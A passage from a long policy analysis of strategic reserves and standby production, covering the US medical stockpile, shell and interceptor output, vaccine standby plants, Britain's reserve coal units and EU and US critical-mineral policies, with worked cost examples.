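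The stock of 12.6 million N95 respirators was far below estimates of need. During the pandemic, federal agencies set a goal of holding 300 million, enough for 90 days. At that rate of use, about 3.3 million a day, the stock would have lasted less than four days. *Estimated number of N95 respirators needed for healthcare workers in acute-care hospitals* put the need at 170 million to more than 3 billion for staff treating hospitalised COVID-19 patients alone.

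| Estimate of need | N95s needed | Share that 12.6 million would meet |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitalised COVID-19 patients, low estimate | 170 million | 7.4% |
| Federal 90-day goal | 300 million | 4.2% |
| Hospitalised COVID-19 patients, high estimate | Over 3 billion | Less than 0.5% |
| CDC's 2015 pandemic model | 1.7 to 7.3 billion | 0.2% to 0.7% |

The stockpile delivered quickly, shipping 90% of its pandemic supplies between 11 and 24 March 2020, including about 12 million N95s, 30 million other masks and 5 million surgical gowns. The Office of Inspector General judged that it had distributed its limited stock effectively. The stock of masks was too small, whereas oil supply in 2026 was limited more by the drawdown rate than by the size of the stocks. On 9 April, Biesecker (2020) reported in *U.S. federal stockpile of medical protective gear is almost empty* that little was left.

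Hospitals and manufacturers kept as little inventory as possible to save money, and the states had no stockpiles of their own. Hospitals bought protective equipment from paint shops and beauty salons, while states competed for supplies with one another and with the federal government.

Congress then provided emergency money again. HHS committed $6.1 billion of pandemic relief to supplies for the stockpile in 2020 and 2021, and by February 2022 the stockpile held 626 million N95s, more than twice its goal. The number of ventilators rose from 19,000 to 158,000. GAO reports that HHS expected to pay $111 million a year, or about $700 per ventilator, to store, repair and deploy them.

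### What expiry costs

HHS has to replace the medical supplies in the US stockpile as they expire. The anthrax vaccine lasts four years and an antiviral pill for smallpox lasts seven, so HHS must replace a quarter of the vaccine and a seventh of the pills each year to maintain its stock. Officials told GAO that for many years these replacements had taken up much of the budget and left little for anything new.

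A government can throw stockpiled goods away when they expire, test them to see whether they last longer than the label says, or rotate them by passing them to hospitals or wholesalers before they expire and buying fresh ones. If a stockpile holds 12 million units that cost $10 each and last four years, throwing them away when they expire means replacing 3 million a year for $30 million. If tests show that the units last six years, the government needs to replace only 2 million a year for $20 million, plus the cost of testing.

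How much of a reserve can be rotated depends on how much hospitals use in ordinary times. Suppose a reserve holds 12 million units, priced at $10 each, that last four years, and hospitals accept only units with at least a year left. Each unit can then spend three years in the reserve, so 4 million must leave every year. If hospitals use that many, none expire, and the reserve loses only the cost of handling and any discount for older goods, which at 10% would be $4 million a year. If hospitals use just 1 million a year, rotation keeps only 3 million units fresh. The other 9 million expire in storage, at an average rate of 2.25 million a year.

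| Method | Units thrown away each year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disposal after four years | 3 million | $30 million |
| Shelf life extended to six years | 2 million | $20 million, plus testing |
| Rotation, hospitals use 4 million a year | None | $4 million, plus handling |
| Rotation, hospitals use 1 million a year | 2.25 million | $23.5 million, plus handling |

Rotation therefore suits saline or gloves much better than anthrax vaccine, which hospitals hardly use. Rotation also gets harder as the reserve grows. If a pandemic raises mask use tenfold, a reserve for 90 days of pandemic use equals about two and a half years of ordinary use, which hospitals could only just use within the three years allowed here. If use rises twentyfold, the reserve equals nearly five years of ordinary use, and part of it will expire.

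In 2022 the managers of the US stockpile had no legal authority to sell its goods, though they had asked for it. They could pay vendors to store and rotate the goods, but they had ended such contracts in 2017 because the contracts cost too much or did little for preparedness. During the pandemic they signed one for an expensive drug with a short shelf life. Officials thought rotating masks this way would generally cost more than it saved.

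The formula N/L also holds only if purchases are spread evenly over the years. A government that buys its whole stock at once with emergency money will see it expire all at once. In the example, it would pay nothing for four years and then face a $120 million bill, probably after people had forgotten the last emergency. This is roughly what happened with the masks bought for H1N1, and the purchases of 2020 and 2021 carry the same risk.

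Keeping enough masks would have been affordable. If respirators cost a dollar each and last five years, maintaining 300 million costs $60 million a year, excluding storage. That is a tenth of the stockpile's budget before the pandemic and about an eighth of what HHS was spending on anthrax and smallpox. Paying for the masks would have meant cutting something else, but they would have cost much less than the shortage did.

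### Storing ingredients instead of medicines

A government can also store active pharmaceutical ingredients, the substances that give medicines their effect. They take up less room than finished medicines and often keep longer, and the same ingredient may go into adult tablets or a children's syrup as needed. But a factory has to turn them into medicine before patients can take them, and for that it needs the right equipment, trained staff, vials or other materials, and regulatory approval.

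A reserve of ingredients works only with standby capacity to turn them into medicines, like the vaccine factories that governments pay to keep ready. If a country stores ingredients for 180 days of normal use and its factories need 60 days to deliver the first medicines, hospitals need 60 days of finished stock to cover the wait. If the factories can meet only half of normal demand, the ingredients will last 360 days, but half the need will go unmet during that time. If a company withholds a medicine and owns the only factory that can make it, the ingredients are useless until someone equips another factory.

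In 2020 the US Department of Health and Human Services set out to add 25 drug ingredients to the national stockpile, but it had cancelled the effort by March 2022. Officials told the Government Accountability Office that other offices were better placed to connect ingredients with the production of finished medicines.

President Trump returned to the idea on 13 August 2025 with an executive order on a separate Strategic Active Pharmaceutical Ingredients Reserve. The order required HHS to list about 26 especially critical drugs and obtain a six-month supply of their ingredients, preferably made in the United States. The storage site was to be ready within 120 days, by mid-December 2025. An executive order cannot provide new money, so filling the reserve depends on funds that HHS already has or that Congress adds. It is unclear how much the reserve holds today.

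### One country's stock and another's shortage

A country that builds a stockpile during a shortage takes supplies from everyone else. Suppose two countries each use 100 units of a drug a year, and factories can make only 200 in total. If one country builds a 90-day stock within a year, it buys about 125 units and leaves 75 for the other. If it spreads the purchases over five years, it leaves 95 a year. Once the stock is full, it can help both countries, because its owner can draw on it in the next shortage instead of bidding against the other. The harm comes mainly from building a stock quickly or at a bad time, or from refusing to share it.

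Governments can limit the harm by buying slowly, pausing when supplies are short and agreeing in advance to share. In 2020, for example, HHS delayed delivery of some supplies it had bought so that manufacturers could sell them on the commercial market first.

The problem is worse in the European Union, where 27 countries with separate health systems buy from many of the same manufacturers. Germany, for instance, has required manufacturers since 2023 to hold several months' stock of many generic medicines. Smaller countries have reason to worry that manufacturers will fill German warehouses before supplying them.

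In July 2025 the European Commission adopted two strategies, neither binding on national governments, for stockpiling and for medical countermeasures (the vaccines, drugs, tests and protective equipment used in health emergencies). The Commission proposed a network in which governments would coordinate their stocks, and a larger role for rescEU, a common reserve that the EU pays for and member countries host.

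The Critical Medicines Act has more force. The European Parliament passed it by a large majority on 25 November 2026, after reaching a deal with member governments in May. The vote completed the legislative process, according to Šaravanja's (2026) Croatian report *Kraj gomilanju zaliha na štetu drugih?* ("An end to stockpiling at others' expense?"). Under the Commission's original proposal, a country that required companies to hold stocks had to ensure that this did not harm supply elsewhere in the EU.

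The Act also makes it easier for countries to buy medicines together and links public funding to manufacturing in Europe. Tomislav Sokol, the Croatian MEP who steered it through Parliament, considers joint purchasing the most important part for Croatia. A small country buying alone has little leverage over a supplier, just as Ford has little over the suppliers of its cheap parts.

On the same day, Parliament approved a broader reform of EU medicines law. The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (2026) reports that the reform sets up closer monitoring of shortages and lets governments require companies to supply enough to meet patients' needs. That power could help a small country whose supplier prefers larger markets, provided the supplier has enough for all its markets.

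Two German industry associations expect the Critical Medicines Act to have little effect in their country, according to Apotheke Adhoc's *Critical Medicines Act*. They say that the Act's funding is far too small and that German law already covers stockpiling. Their members could receive the money, so it is unsurprising that they call it too small. Germany's neighbours should be more worried by the claim about existing law, because if it is right, the Act will change German stockpiling little.

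## Munitions, vaccine and power plants kept ready for emergencies

Governments pay to keep factories and power stations ready for emergencies that stockpiles can't cover. Some goods can't be stored because they haven't been invented yet, as with COVID-19 vaccines in 2019, and some emergencies outlast any affordable stock. Several of these standby arrangements have faced a real emergency since 2020, and most of those delivered less than promised.

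### What keeps a plant warm

A plant stays ready for an emergency mainly because it has orders, which cover the wages of workers who know the process and keep them in practice. Someone also has to maintain the machines and special tools, keep licences valid, hold enough raw material for the first weeks of production, and run the line occasionally to check that it works. A gap in any of these can stop production. A well-equipped vaccine factory can't ship doses without regulatory approval, and a shell factory without explosives can make only steel casings.

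The lowest output that keeps a production line viable is its minimum sustaining rate. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Industrial Capabilities Program (ICP)* (2011), an instruction for the agency that buys the US military's general supplies, calculates it as the output at which a manufacturer just covers its fixed costs:

minimum sustaining rate = yearly fixed costs / (price − variable cost per unit).

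Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $12 million a year and sells a part for $600 that costs $360 in labour and materials. Each sale contributes $240 to the fixed costs, so the factory must sell 50,000 parts a year to cover them. This is its minimum sustaining rate. If the military needs only 20,000 parts, it can buy the other 30,000 for $18 million and store them, or it can pay the $7.2 million of fixed costs that its normal orders leave uncovered and receive no extra parts. The Defense Logistics Agency suggests paying the fixed costs when the parts would expire or the reserve is already full. It also tells its analysts to check whether the factory is larger than it needs to be. If the owner could scrap some machines and cut fixed costs to $8 million, the minimum sustaining rate would fall to about 33,000.

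A cheaper option is a "smart shutdown", in which production stops but someone stores the tools, films the process, stocks critical materials and keeps track of the skilled workers. Restarting the plant takes longer because it is no longer kept warm. The agency recommends paying to keep a line open only if rebuilding it later would take too long or cost too much.

Covering the fixed costs may still not be enough, because workers who make very few units lose their skill. GAO's *Production Rate Effects and Breaks in Production* explains how to estimate the loss. An analyst first works out how much of the learning a break has erased, then finds the earlier unit that took as long as the next one will. For example, if the first unit takes 100 hours and every doubling of total output cuts the time by 10%, the 64th takes 53 hours. A break that erases half of that improvement pushes the time back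 up to about 77 hours, roughly what the sixth unit took. The factory then has to make almost 60 more units to get back to 53 hours, probably in the middle of an emergency.

### A yearly fee or a larger stock

The medical stock of 12 million units described earlier, at $10 each with a shelf life of four years, costs $30 million a year to replace. Storage at 25 cents a unit adds $3 million a year. Suppose instead that a manufacturer charges $15 million a year to keep a plant ready to make a million units a month, and that an emergency would use units at that rate for a year. The government would still need enough stock to last until the plant starts production.

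| Shelf life | Time to start the plant | Yearly cost of stock alone | Yearly cost of the plant and a smaller stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 3 months | $33 million | $23.3 million |
| 4 years | 6 months | $33 million | $31.5 million |
| 40 years | 3 months | $6 million | $16.5 million |

The plant is cheaper for goods that expire quickly, provided it starts quickly. Stock is much cheaper for goods that keep for decades, such as most ammunition. Interest at 4% on the $120 million tied up in stock would add $4.8 million a year, which doesn't change that result. The units made during the emergency cost extra, but a government would also have to pay to replace any stock it used.

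This comparison assumes that the length of the emergency is known. If it lasts two years, a one-year stock runs out halfway through, while the plant can keep producing as long as its own supplies last. This is why armies with full ammunition stores also want factories kept ready to produce more.

### Artillery shells after 2022

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States made about 14,000 shells a month for its standard 155 mm howitzers. After the Cold War, planners expected short regional wars and built an industry to produce efficiently at peacetime rates, as the defence analyst Mark Cancian told Federal News Network (2026).

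The United States then sent Ukraine more than 3 million shells. Training and foreign sales brought the total fall in its stocks to more than 3.6 million, according to *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026). Replacing them would take 21 years at 14,000 a month, or three years at the 100,000 a month that the Pentagon aimed to reach by October 2025. By March 2026 the rate was only 36,000 a month. At that rate, replacement would take more than eight years, even if the United States fired and sold no shells in the meantime.

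Money was not the main constraint on shell production. The Army spent $4.5 billion on it between February 2022 and September 2025 (Vandiver 2026). *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (Minadeo 2025) reports that output reached 40,000 shells a month in 2024 and was still at that level in July 2025, when the Army moved its target date to mid-2026. The later figure of 36,000 may reflect a fall in output, or only a difference in how the Army and its inspectors counted.

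The inspectors' figures come from *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026), by the Office of Inspector General of the Department of War (DoW), the administration's name for the Defense Department. One set of factories forges and machines the shells' steel bodies, and another fills them with explosive and packs them. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the planned and actual output of the factories that make the bodies.

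| Factory | Planned bodies a month | Actual, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | About 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | None |

The Mesquite plant cost the Army $469 million and opened in May 2024. Its operator, General Dynamics, had proposed adapting machines designed for an older shell because they were available sooner than new ones. Army officials knew the process was unproven and called the plant a "high-risk, high-reward" opportunity. Nearly two years after opening, the plant had not made a single shell body that met the specification. General Dynamics is now spending $200 million of its own money to replace the equipment, and the Army has cut its plan for the site to 20,000 shell bodies a month, mostly for foreign buyers.

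All the growth in output therefore came from lines that were already running. They raised production about two and a half times in four years, a respectable result for old plants, one of them in century-old buildings. But a government that wants seven times its normal output needs new plants, and it can't count on them to work as soon as they open.

Spending on one stage also does little good if another is slower. Army Times (2026) quotes the inspectors' finding that steel bodies limit progress toward 100,000 shells. The Army expects new plants in Kansas and Arkansas and improvements in Iowa to let it fill and pack 140,000 a month by December 2027. Without Mesquite, the other three factories would supply only 71,000 bodies, leaving about half of that capacity idle. In March, though, filling and packing was probably a constraint as well, since the factories were making about 46,000 bodies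 a month and the Army was finishing only 36,000 shells.

Explosives are another weak point, and the clearest example of what happens when nobody keeps idle production lines ready. The United States stopped making TNT in 1986 and, apart from a brief restart in 2005, has bought it abroad since. A replacement plant in Kentucky has $404 million in funding and should be complete in February 2029, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army commits $404M to build its first TNT plant*. The company building it belongs to Repkon, the Turkish firm whose machines General Dynamics is removing from Mesquite. RDX, a more powerful explosive, came from five American civilian plants in 1980 and now comes from a single site in Tennessee, according to the Modern War Institute. Congress paid for a second RDX line in Louisiana in the late 1980s, but it wound down in the 1990s.

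The Army is trying to avoid another cycle of closure and rebuilding. In July 2026 it began work on a shell-filling plant in Iowa that can run at wartime rates or at a lower minimum sustaining rate, according to Chambers (2026), in *Army breaks ground on state-of-the-art ammunition plant in Iowa*. Even the minimum rate will require continued orders. Defense Daily's *MSM North America Awarded $632.5 Million* reports that the plant should open in September 2029. By then the supply of guns may limit how many shells can be fired, because barrels wear out and the government's only barrel plant is struggling to meet demand, according to Peck (2026), in *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand*.

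### Interceptors in the Iran war

Missile interceptors are much harder to replace than shells. The United States began the Iran war with 2,330 of the newest Patriot interceptors and used between 1,060 and 1,430 of them, according to Small Wars Journal. It used half the stock in the first 39 days, about 30 a day. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, could make roughly 600 a year, or 1.6 a day.

No realistic standby capacity would have closed that gap. Lockheed Martin plans to make 2,000 interceptors a year by 2030, which is only 5.5 a day. In a short, intense war, a side that runs out of interceptors has to fight on without them, and new production mostly helps in the next war. The remaining 900 to 1,270 Patriots would have lasted another 30 to 42 days at the same rate of use.

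Task & Purpose's *It could take the US military 3 years to restock* reports that the stock of THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles at higher altitudes, may have fallen from 452 to between 234 and 278. *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that restocking Patriots, THAADs and Tomahawk cruise missiles will take three years or more. Dividing the losses by yearly output gives only about two years for Patriots or THAADs. The estimate is longer because systems of this kind take 25 to 51 months to make and allies have ordered some of the output. Cancian told Task & Purpose that the White House could shorten the wait by sending all new interceptors to American forces first. This would make allies wait longer.

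He also judged that the United States had enough interceptors left to keep fighting Iran for some time, but had lost its protection against a second war, for instance with China.

In July the Pentagon awarded Lockheed Martin a contract worth up to $58.6 billion to triple Patriot output. Payment is not fully assured, because 92% of the Patriots requested for fiscal year 2027 depended on a spending bill whose passage was unclear, according to CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* Companies have to build factories and hire staff years before most of the missiles are due, so they bear the loss if Congress does not provide the money. JINSA (2026), a pro-defence research group in Washington, warns that more orders alone will not speed up output, because there are too few workers and suppliers and too little plant capacity.

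Simpler weapons may be better against some threats. The Army bought 13,000 interceptor drones at less than $10,000 each to stop Iranian attack drones, while a Patriot interceptor costs $3.9 million. The Army is also seeking missile interceptors for under $1 million each. CSIS expects cheap weapons to arrive in quantity sooner than expensive ones, whose designers focused on performance and gave little thought to mass production. Cheap drones can't stop ballistic missiles, but using them against slow targets saves Patriots for targets that need them.

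### Bases that can run without the grid

On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, established FORTRESS America, a programme to keep American forces working if an enemy disrupts supplies inside the United States. It covers energy, supply chains, communications (including those in space), a strategic defence reserve, and the protection of bases against physical and cyber attack. Its most specific requirement is that major bases be able to run for 90 days without outside supplies (Cook, 2026, *What is FORTRESS?*).

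The Army's earlier standard was 14 days of power and water for critical missions. A base that relies on diesel generators for an essential load of 10 megawatts burns about 17,000 gallons a day, so it needs roughly 235,000 gallons for 14 days and 1.5 million for 90 days. Diesel also deteriorates in storage, and a base that burns little of it in normal times can't use that much before it goes bad.

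A reactor avoids most of this because it can run for years without refuelling. Skinner (2026) reports in *Map shows US military bases preparing for major power outages* that the Army has chosen five bases for small reactors under a separate programme called Janus. Reactors also shut down for repairs or faults, so the bases will still need generators and some fuel.

FORTRESS also puts reserves of fuel, munitions and minerals in the United States, in case sabotage or cyberattacks close factories there. During the Cold War, by contrast, the Pentagon kept at least as much equipment overseas, near the expected battlefields, as at home, according to an analyst quoted in *'On par with what the DoD pursued during the Cold War'* (Lin, 2026). The concern about sabotage and cyberattacks has some basis. In December 2025 attackers whom Poland linked to Russian intelligence hit about 30 renewable energy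 sites and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, although Poland avoided a major outage.

For now FORTRESS is mostly a plan. The Defense News article *Pentagon Launches FORTRESS Initiative to Make Major U.S. Bases Self-Sufficient* reports that the Pentagon is assessing about 500 installations and has set no deadline for the 90-day standard. The cost of FORTRESS is unclear, and Cook reports that an official admitted parts of it could take years. It also protects only the bases. In a long blackout, a civilian hospital outside the gate might have to compete with the base for diesel.

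### Vaccine plants in America and Europe

In 2012 the US health department, HHS, signed contracts worth about $400 million for three standby centres, run by Emergent BioSolutions in Baltimore, Novartis in North Carolina and Texas A&M University. The centres were to develop products against rare threats in normal times and switch to mass production in a pandemic. The Texas centre had to be able to deliver 50 million doses of influenza vaccine within four months, the first within 12 weeks.

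When COVID-19 arrived, HHS gave Emergent an order worth $628 million. Most of the money reserved space in the Baltimore plant, for about $27 million a month. The plant had done little large-scale production. In June 2020 an official reviewing it for the government warned that it had too few trained staff and would need close monitoring.

Emergent made the active ingredients of Johnson & Johnson's and AstraZeneca's vaccines there. In early 2021, material from the AstraZeneca vaccine contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's, ruining the equivalent of up to 15 million doses. Inspectors found dirty conditions and poorly trained workers, and production stopped for more than three months. HHS ended the contract in November 2021. A congressional investigation concluded in 2022 that Emergent's failures had led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine ingredient. In 2025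 Emergent sold the plant to Syngene, an Indian manufacturer, for $36.5 million.

HHS had paid for the Baltimore plant's building and equipment, but had given its staff too little regular work to learn mass production. Staff who make the same product every week regularly practise cleaning and testing. The Baltimore staff had to learn to make two new, urgently needed products at once, at full scale.

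The other centres had different problems. HHS reserved the Texas plant, by then run by Fujifilm, for a Novavax vaccine that American regulators did not authorise until July 2022, long after other vaccines were plentiful. The North Carolina plant was built for influenza and was of little use against a coronavirus, but it is the best example of a warm plant among the three. Its present owner, CSL Seqirus, makes seasonal influenza vaccine there every year, which pays the staff and keeps the licence current. In 2024 HHS ordered 4.8 million doses of bird flu vaccine from the company. HHS has since replaced the three-centre system with a consortium of many manufacturers that bid for individual jobs.

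In June 2023 the European Commission signed the EU FAB contracts, which reserve vaccine production capacity at working manufacturers, including Pfizer and the Spanish company HIPRA. The EU pays up to €160 million a year and can call for up to 325 million doses a year in a health emergency. The contracts cover several vaccine technologies because nobody knows which will work against the next virus.

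The fee comes to about 49 cents a year for each dose of capacity. The EU reportedly paid Pfizer €15.50 a dose for its first COVID-19 vaccines, so the yearly fee is about 3% of what 325 million doses would cost at that price. That is cheap if the capacity really exists, and stockpiling isn't an alternative because nobody can store a vaccine against an unknown virus. But Pfizer would presumably make vaccine in a pandemic without a fee, so the EU is partly paying to be supplied before other buyers.

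The contracts have not been tested in a pandemic, and delivery of the promised 325 million doses depends on the companies honouring them. A government that fears a supplier might withhold supplies, whether or not the supplier is run by AI, would need the right and the staff to run the plant itself.

### Coal units that Britain paid for and hardly used

In the summer of 2022, Russia was cutting gas supplies to Europe and about half of France's nuclear reactors were out of service. National Grid ESO, which then ran Britain's electricity system, paid three companies to keep five old coal-fired units available from October to March. Together the units could supply about 2 gigawatts. The companies could not sell this power on the market, because National Grid ESO wanted it only as a last resort.

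The operator estimated that the contracts would cost between £220 million and £420 million, depending largely on the price of coal. Several times that winter, it told some units to warm up and then stood them down. The only day any of them supplied the grid was 7 March 2023, when two units at West Burton ran during a cold spell. If they generated 5,000 megawatt-hours that day, the contracts cost between £44,000 and £84,000 per megawatt-hour, hundreds of times the usual price of electricity.

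That comparison would make nearly all insurance look wasteful. It is fairer to judge the contracts by what the operator could have known in the summer of 2022 and what a shortage would have cost. A 2013 study for the British government estimated that an unexpected power cut costs about £17,000 for each megawatt-hour that customers go without. At that rate, an hour in which all five units prevented cuts would be worth £34 million, and 6 to 12 such hours would cover the cost of the contracts.

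| Hours of a 2-gigawatt shortage in a bad winter | Cost of the power cuts | Probability at which the contracts break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | £340 million | 65% at the low price, never at the high price |
| 30 | £1.02 billion | 22% to 41% |
| 100 | £3.4 billion | 6% to 12% |

In October 2022 the operator warned that if gas ran short and imports failed, it might have to cut off customers' power for three hours at a time. A 40% chance of 30 hours of cuts would have been a very pessimistic forecast, but a 10% chance of 100 hours was not absurd when gas and French nuclear power were both in doubt. The contracts were therefore defensible, though not an obvious bargain. The winter turned out fairly mild, but nobody could have known that when the operator signed them.

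The price is easier to criticise, because the operator arranged the reserve during the crisis, when coal was close to a record high. A reserve arranged in 2020 would probably have cost much less. The operator also had a cheaper way to cover small shortages. That winter it paid households and businesses to use less electricity at peak times, guaranteeing £3,000 a megawatt-hour in tests. They saved about 3,300 megawatt-hours over 22 events, which was useful on evenings when supply was tight but far too little for a shortage lasting days.

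The operator tried to arrange coal contracts for the following winter too, but the owners of Drax and West Burton declined and closed their units as planned. Britain's last coal-fired power station closed in September 2024.

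## Critical minerals: the EU Critical Raw Materials Act and Project Vault

Governments call a mineral critical when industry depends on it and its supply could easily fail. China dominates the processing of many of these minerals, and since 2023 it has put export controls on rare earths, gallium, germanium, graphite, tungsten and several others. The European Union has responded mainly by encouraging companies to build mines, refineries and recycling plants. The United States is doing the same, and is also setting up Project Vault, a stockpile for civilian manufacturers, and guaranteeing one producer's price.

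### Why ore in a warehouse may not help

Rare-earth ore needs several stages of processing before a carmaker can use it. The rare earths are 17 metals that usually occur mixed together, and the strong magnets in electric motors contain one of them, neodymium, along with iron and boron. To make a magnet, a company first concentrates the ore and dissolves it. It then separates the metals, which takes hundreds of steps with solvents because they are chemically almost identical. The separated oxide has to be turned into metal and then into an alloy. Finally, a magnet maker grinds the alloy to powder, presses it in a magnetic field and bakes it solid. A country that lacks plants for any one of these steps has to send its material abroad.

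Most Western countries lack several critical minerals. *Demand-led Reserves* (Woolcott, 2026) reports that foreign plants process over 70% of the world's lithium, 80% of its cobalt and up to 90% of its rare earths. According to Lin, American demand for the most common type of rare-earth magnet was about 48,000 tonnes in 2025, and domestic sources supplied 300 tonnes, or 0.6%. American companies expect to have capacity for about 5,000 tonnes a year by the end of 2026.

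If magnet imports stopped, the United States would need about 11,800 tonnes of magnets for 90 days of normal use. Its plants can make 5,000 tonnes a year, or about 1,200 tonnes in that time, however much ore or refined metal the country had stored. Magnet plants would therefore limit how quickly those stocks could be used, much as refineries limited how quickly crude oil could become diesel in 2026. The demand figure probably includes magnets inside imported motors and electronics, so American factories would need fewer to keep running, but the gap would still be large.

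A stock of finished magnets would help from the first day of a shortage. However, magnets come in many sizes and grades, so a buyer has to know in advance which ones its products will need. Manufacturers know this best. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week in May 2025 because it ran short of rare earths, and a week's supply of the right magnets might have kept the plant open.

Tungsten, a hard metal used in cutting tools and ammunition, is also scarce at the mining stage. American companies have not mined it commercially since 2015, when cheaper imports undercut them. An analyst quoted by Lin considers it a priority for the domestic reserves planned under the Pentagon's FORTRESS programme. Even a $2 billion tungsten deal will take years to add much to those reserves.

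### What the EU's targets require

The EU's Critical Raw Materials Act took effect on 23 May 2024. It lists 34 critical materials and classes 17 of them as strategic because batteries, aircraft, weapons and similar technologies depend on them. By 2030, the EU should be able to mine at least 10% of the strategic materials it uses each year, process 40% and recycle 25%. No single outside country should supply more than 65% of any strategic material the EU uses.

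The Council of the EU's *The critical raw materials act* explains that these benchmarks are not binding. They apply to the EU as a whole, so no country or company has its own target, and nobody is fined if the EU falls short. If the EU seems likely to miss them, the European Commission must consider whether further measures are justified, but it doesn't have to propose any.

The EU could meet every benchmark in the Act and still lose most of its supply of a material at once. Suppose a factory uses 100 units a day and buys 65 of them from one country. If that country stops exporting, the factory needs a stock of 1,950 units to cover the shortfall for 30 days, or 5,850 for 90 days. The Act doesn't require it to hold either amount.

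The processing target is also four times the mining target, so many European refineries would depend on scrap or imported ore, which makes them hard to finance. AT Minerals' *EU risks running short of raw materials for renewables* describes the European Court of Auditors' warning of a vicious circle, in which a lack of supply holds back processing plants and the lack of plants weakens the reason to secure supply.

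### Strategic projects and measured progress

The Act's main tool is the strategic project, a mine, refinery or recycling plant that the Commission has chosen as a priority. The project's owner gets easier access to finance and a faster permit decision. Authorities must decide within 27 months on a mine and within 15 months on a processing or recycling plant.

The Commission chose 60 projects in 2025, 47 of them in the EU, and another 46 from 102 applications in October 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU critical raw materials drive may hit ambitious 2030 benchmarks* (2026) reports the Commission's estimate that together the projects could meet the mining benchmark for lithium, nickel, rare earths, magnesium and tungsten, the processing benchmark for lithium and rare earths, and the recycling benchmark for lithium, cobalt and rare earths. For cobalt processing, they would reach 89% of the benchmark.

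That estimate assumes the companies finish their projects and run them as planned. By October 2026, 25 of the projects chosen in 2025 had completed an environmental assessment and 17 had a construction permit. A newly chosen mine that had not yet applied might not get its permit until early 2029, which would leave at most two years to build it before the end of 2030.

The European Court of Auditors was much less optimistic than the Commission. *Critical raw materials for the energy transition* (2026) examined the 26 critical materials used in renewable energy technology. The EU imports its entire supply of 10 of them and recycles none of 10, though the two groups may overlap. It processes none of the rare earths it uses, so processing 40% by 2030 would mean building almost a whole industry in four years.

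Hub-4's *EU risks running short of raw materials for renewables* reports that the auditors found efforts to diversify imports had produced no tangible results and many projects were unlikely to succeed in time. The auditors also criticised the recycling targets, most of which give companies no reason to recover particular materials, according to Batteries International's *EU ‘failing to grip battery material supplies’, report says* (2026). A recycler can therefore meet a weight-based target by recovering the common metals in a product and discarding the scarce ones.

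The audit came out in February 2026, before the second group of projects, and the Commission expects progress. Imports of critical raw materials from Canada rose 62% in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Critical raw material imports soar under EU deals, bolstering economic security* (2026). But one year's growth from one country doesn't establish that the EU now depends less on China, and permits alone don't add to supply, so the evidence so far fits the auditors' view better than the Commission's.

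### Paying for plants and collecting scrap

High costs are one reason for the slow progress. The European Commission's *RESourceEU Action Plan* (December 2025) says making magnets in the EU can cost three times as much as elsewhere. European manufacturers hesitate to sign long-term contracts at such prices, and investors hesitate to pay for plants without those contracts.

RESourceEU aimed to mobilise €3 billion of EU money within a year. The Commission calculated that the most advanced projects needed about €2.15 billion and could cut dependence on a single country for batteries, rare earths and defence materials by 30% to 50% by 2029. RESourceEU first supported a lithium project in Germany, which received €250 million from the European Investment Bank, and a molybdenum mine in Greenland.

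Recycling may be the quickest way to obtain rare earths. Europe now recycles less than 1% of them, while old magnets are exported as scrap or end up in landfill. The Commission estimates that within a few years European recyclers could contribute to making 3,800 tonnes of magnets a year, about a fifth of current EU demand. It wants powers to restrict scrap exports so that these recyclers have the material they need, but this would also reduce the supply to recyclers elsewhere.

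### Company assessments and common stocks

Under the current Act, national governments identify large companies that use strategic materials in products such as batteries, aircraft and advanced chips. At least every three years, these companies must map where their materials come from and assess how a supply disruption would affect them. This could uncover the kind of cheap but essential part that Ford's purchasing staff had overlooked. But an assessment doesn't create a stockpile, and a company may find a weakness and decide that fixing it costs too much.

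In December 2025 the Commission proposed amendments under which it could eventually compel such companies to diversify if they failed to act on serious vulnerabilities. National governments agreed their position in the Council on 4 March 2026. They want company boards and governments to receive warnings of supply risks, and they want clearer limits on the Commission's powers. Parliament adopted its position on 20 October by 470 votes to 83, with 108 abstentions. Parliament wants the Commission, rather than national governments, to identify the companies, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push export controls, €2b centre to secure critical resources* (2026). Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text.

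The EU has made less progress on stockpiling. The Act lets the Commission compare national stocks and recommend changes, but it does not require any country to build one. RESourceEU acknowledged that the EU had no standing arrangement to manage stocks of critical minerals or release them fairly between countries. Many companies buy material only when they need it, partly because they lack storage and finance, and partly because specifications change while material is in storage. Another reason is that China limits export licences, so a company may struggle to buy enough for current production, let alone for a reserve.

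The Commission and several governments planned to start a stockpiling pilot in early 2026 to work out how to jointly buy, store and release materials. It is unclear how much the pilot has bought, if anything. A new European Critical Raw Materials Centre, modelled on a Japanese agency, would later take over. Parliament wants the centre to be an independent EU agency with access to a €2 billion fund, but that money is part of the EU budget for 2028 to 2034.

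### How Project Vault works

Project Vault is meant to build an actual stock. Unlike the oil reserve, it will hold what manufacturers choose. The US Export-Import Bank (EXIM) approved a loan of up to $10 billion for the project on 2 February 2026, the largest in its history (EXIM, 2026). EXIM's *Week in Review* reports nearly $2 billion more from private investors, which brings the plan to about $12 billion. The borrower is a private company, now called VaultCo.

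Under the plan, a manufacturer gives VaultCo a list of the materials it wants, commits to buy them at a set price and pays some fees upfront, according to Axios' *What to watch in new Trump $12 billion critical-minerals plan* (2026). Commodity traders then find and deliver the materials, and VaultCo stores them in the United States. The list can include any of the 60 minerals that the US government classes as critical. Boeing, GE Vernova and the battery maker Clarios were among the first companies to express interest.

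CSIS's *Project Vault* sets out the rules for payment and release.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
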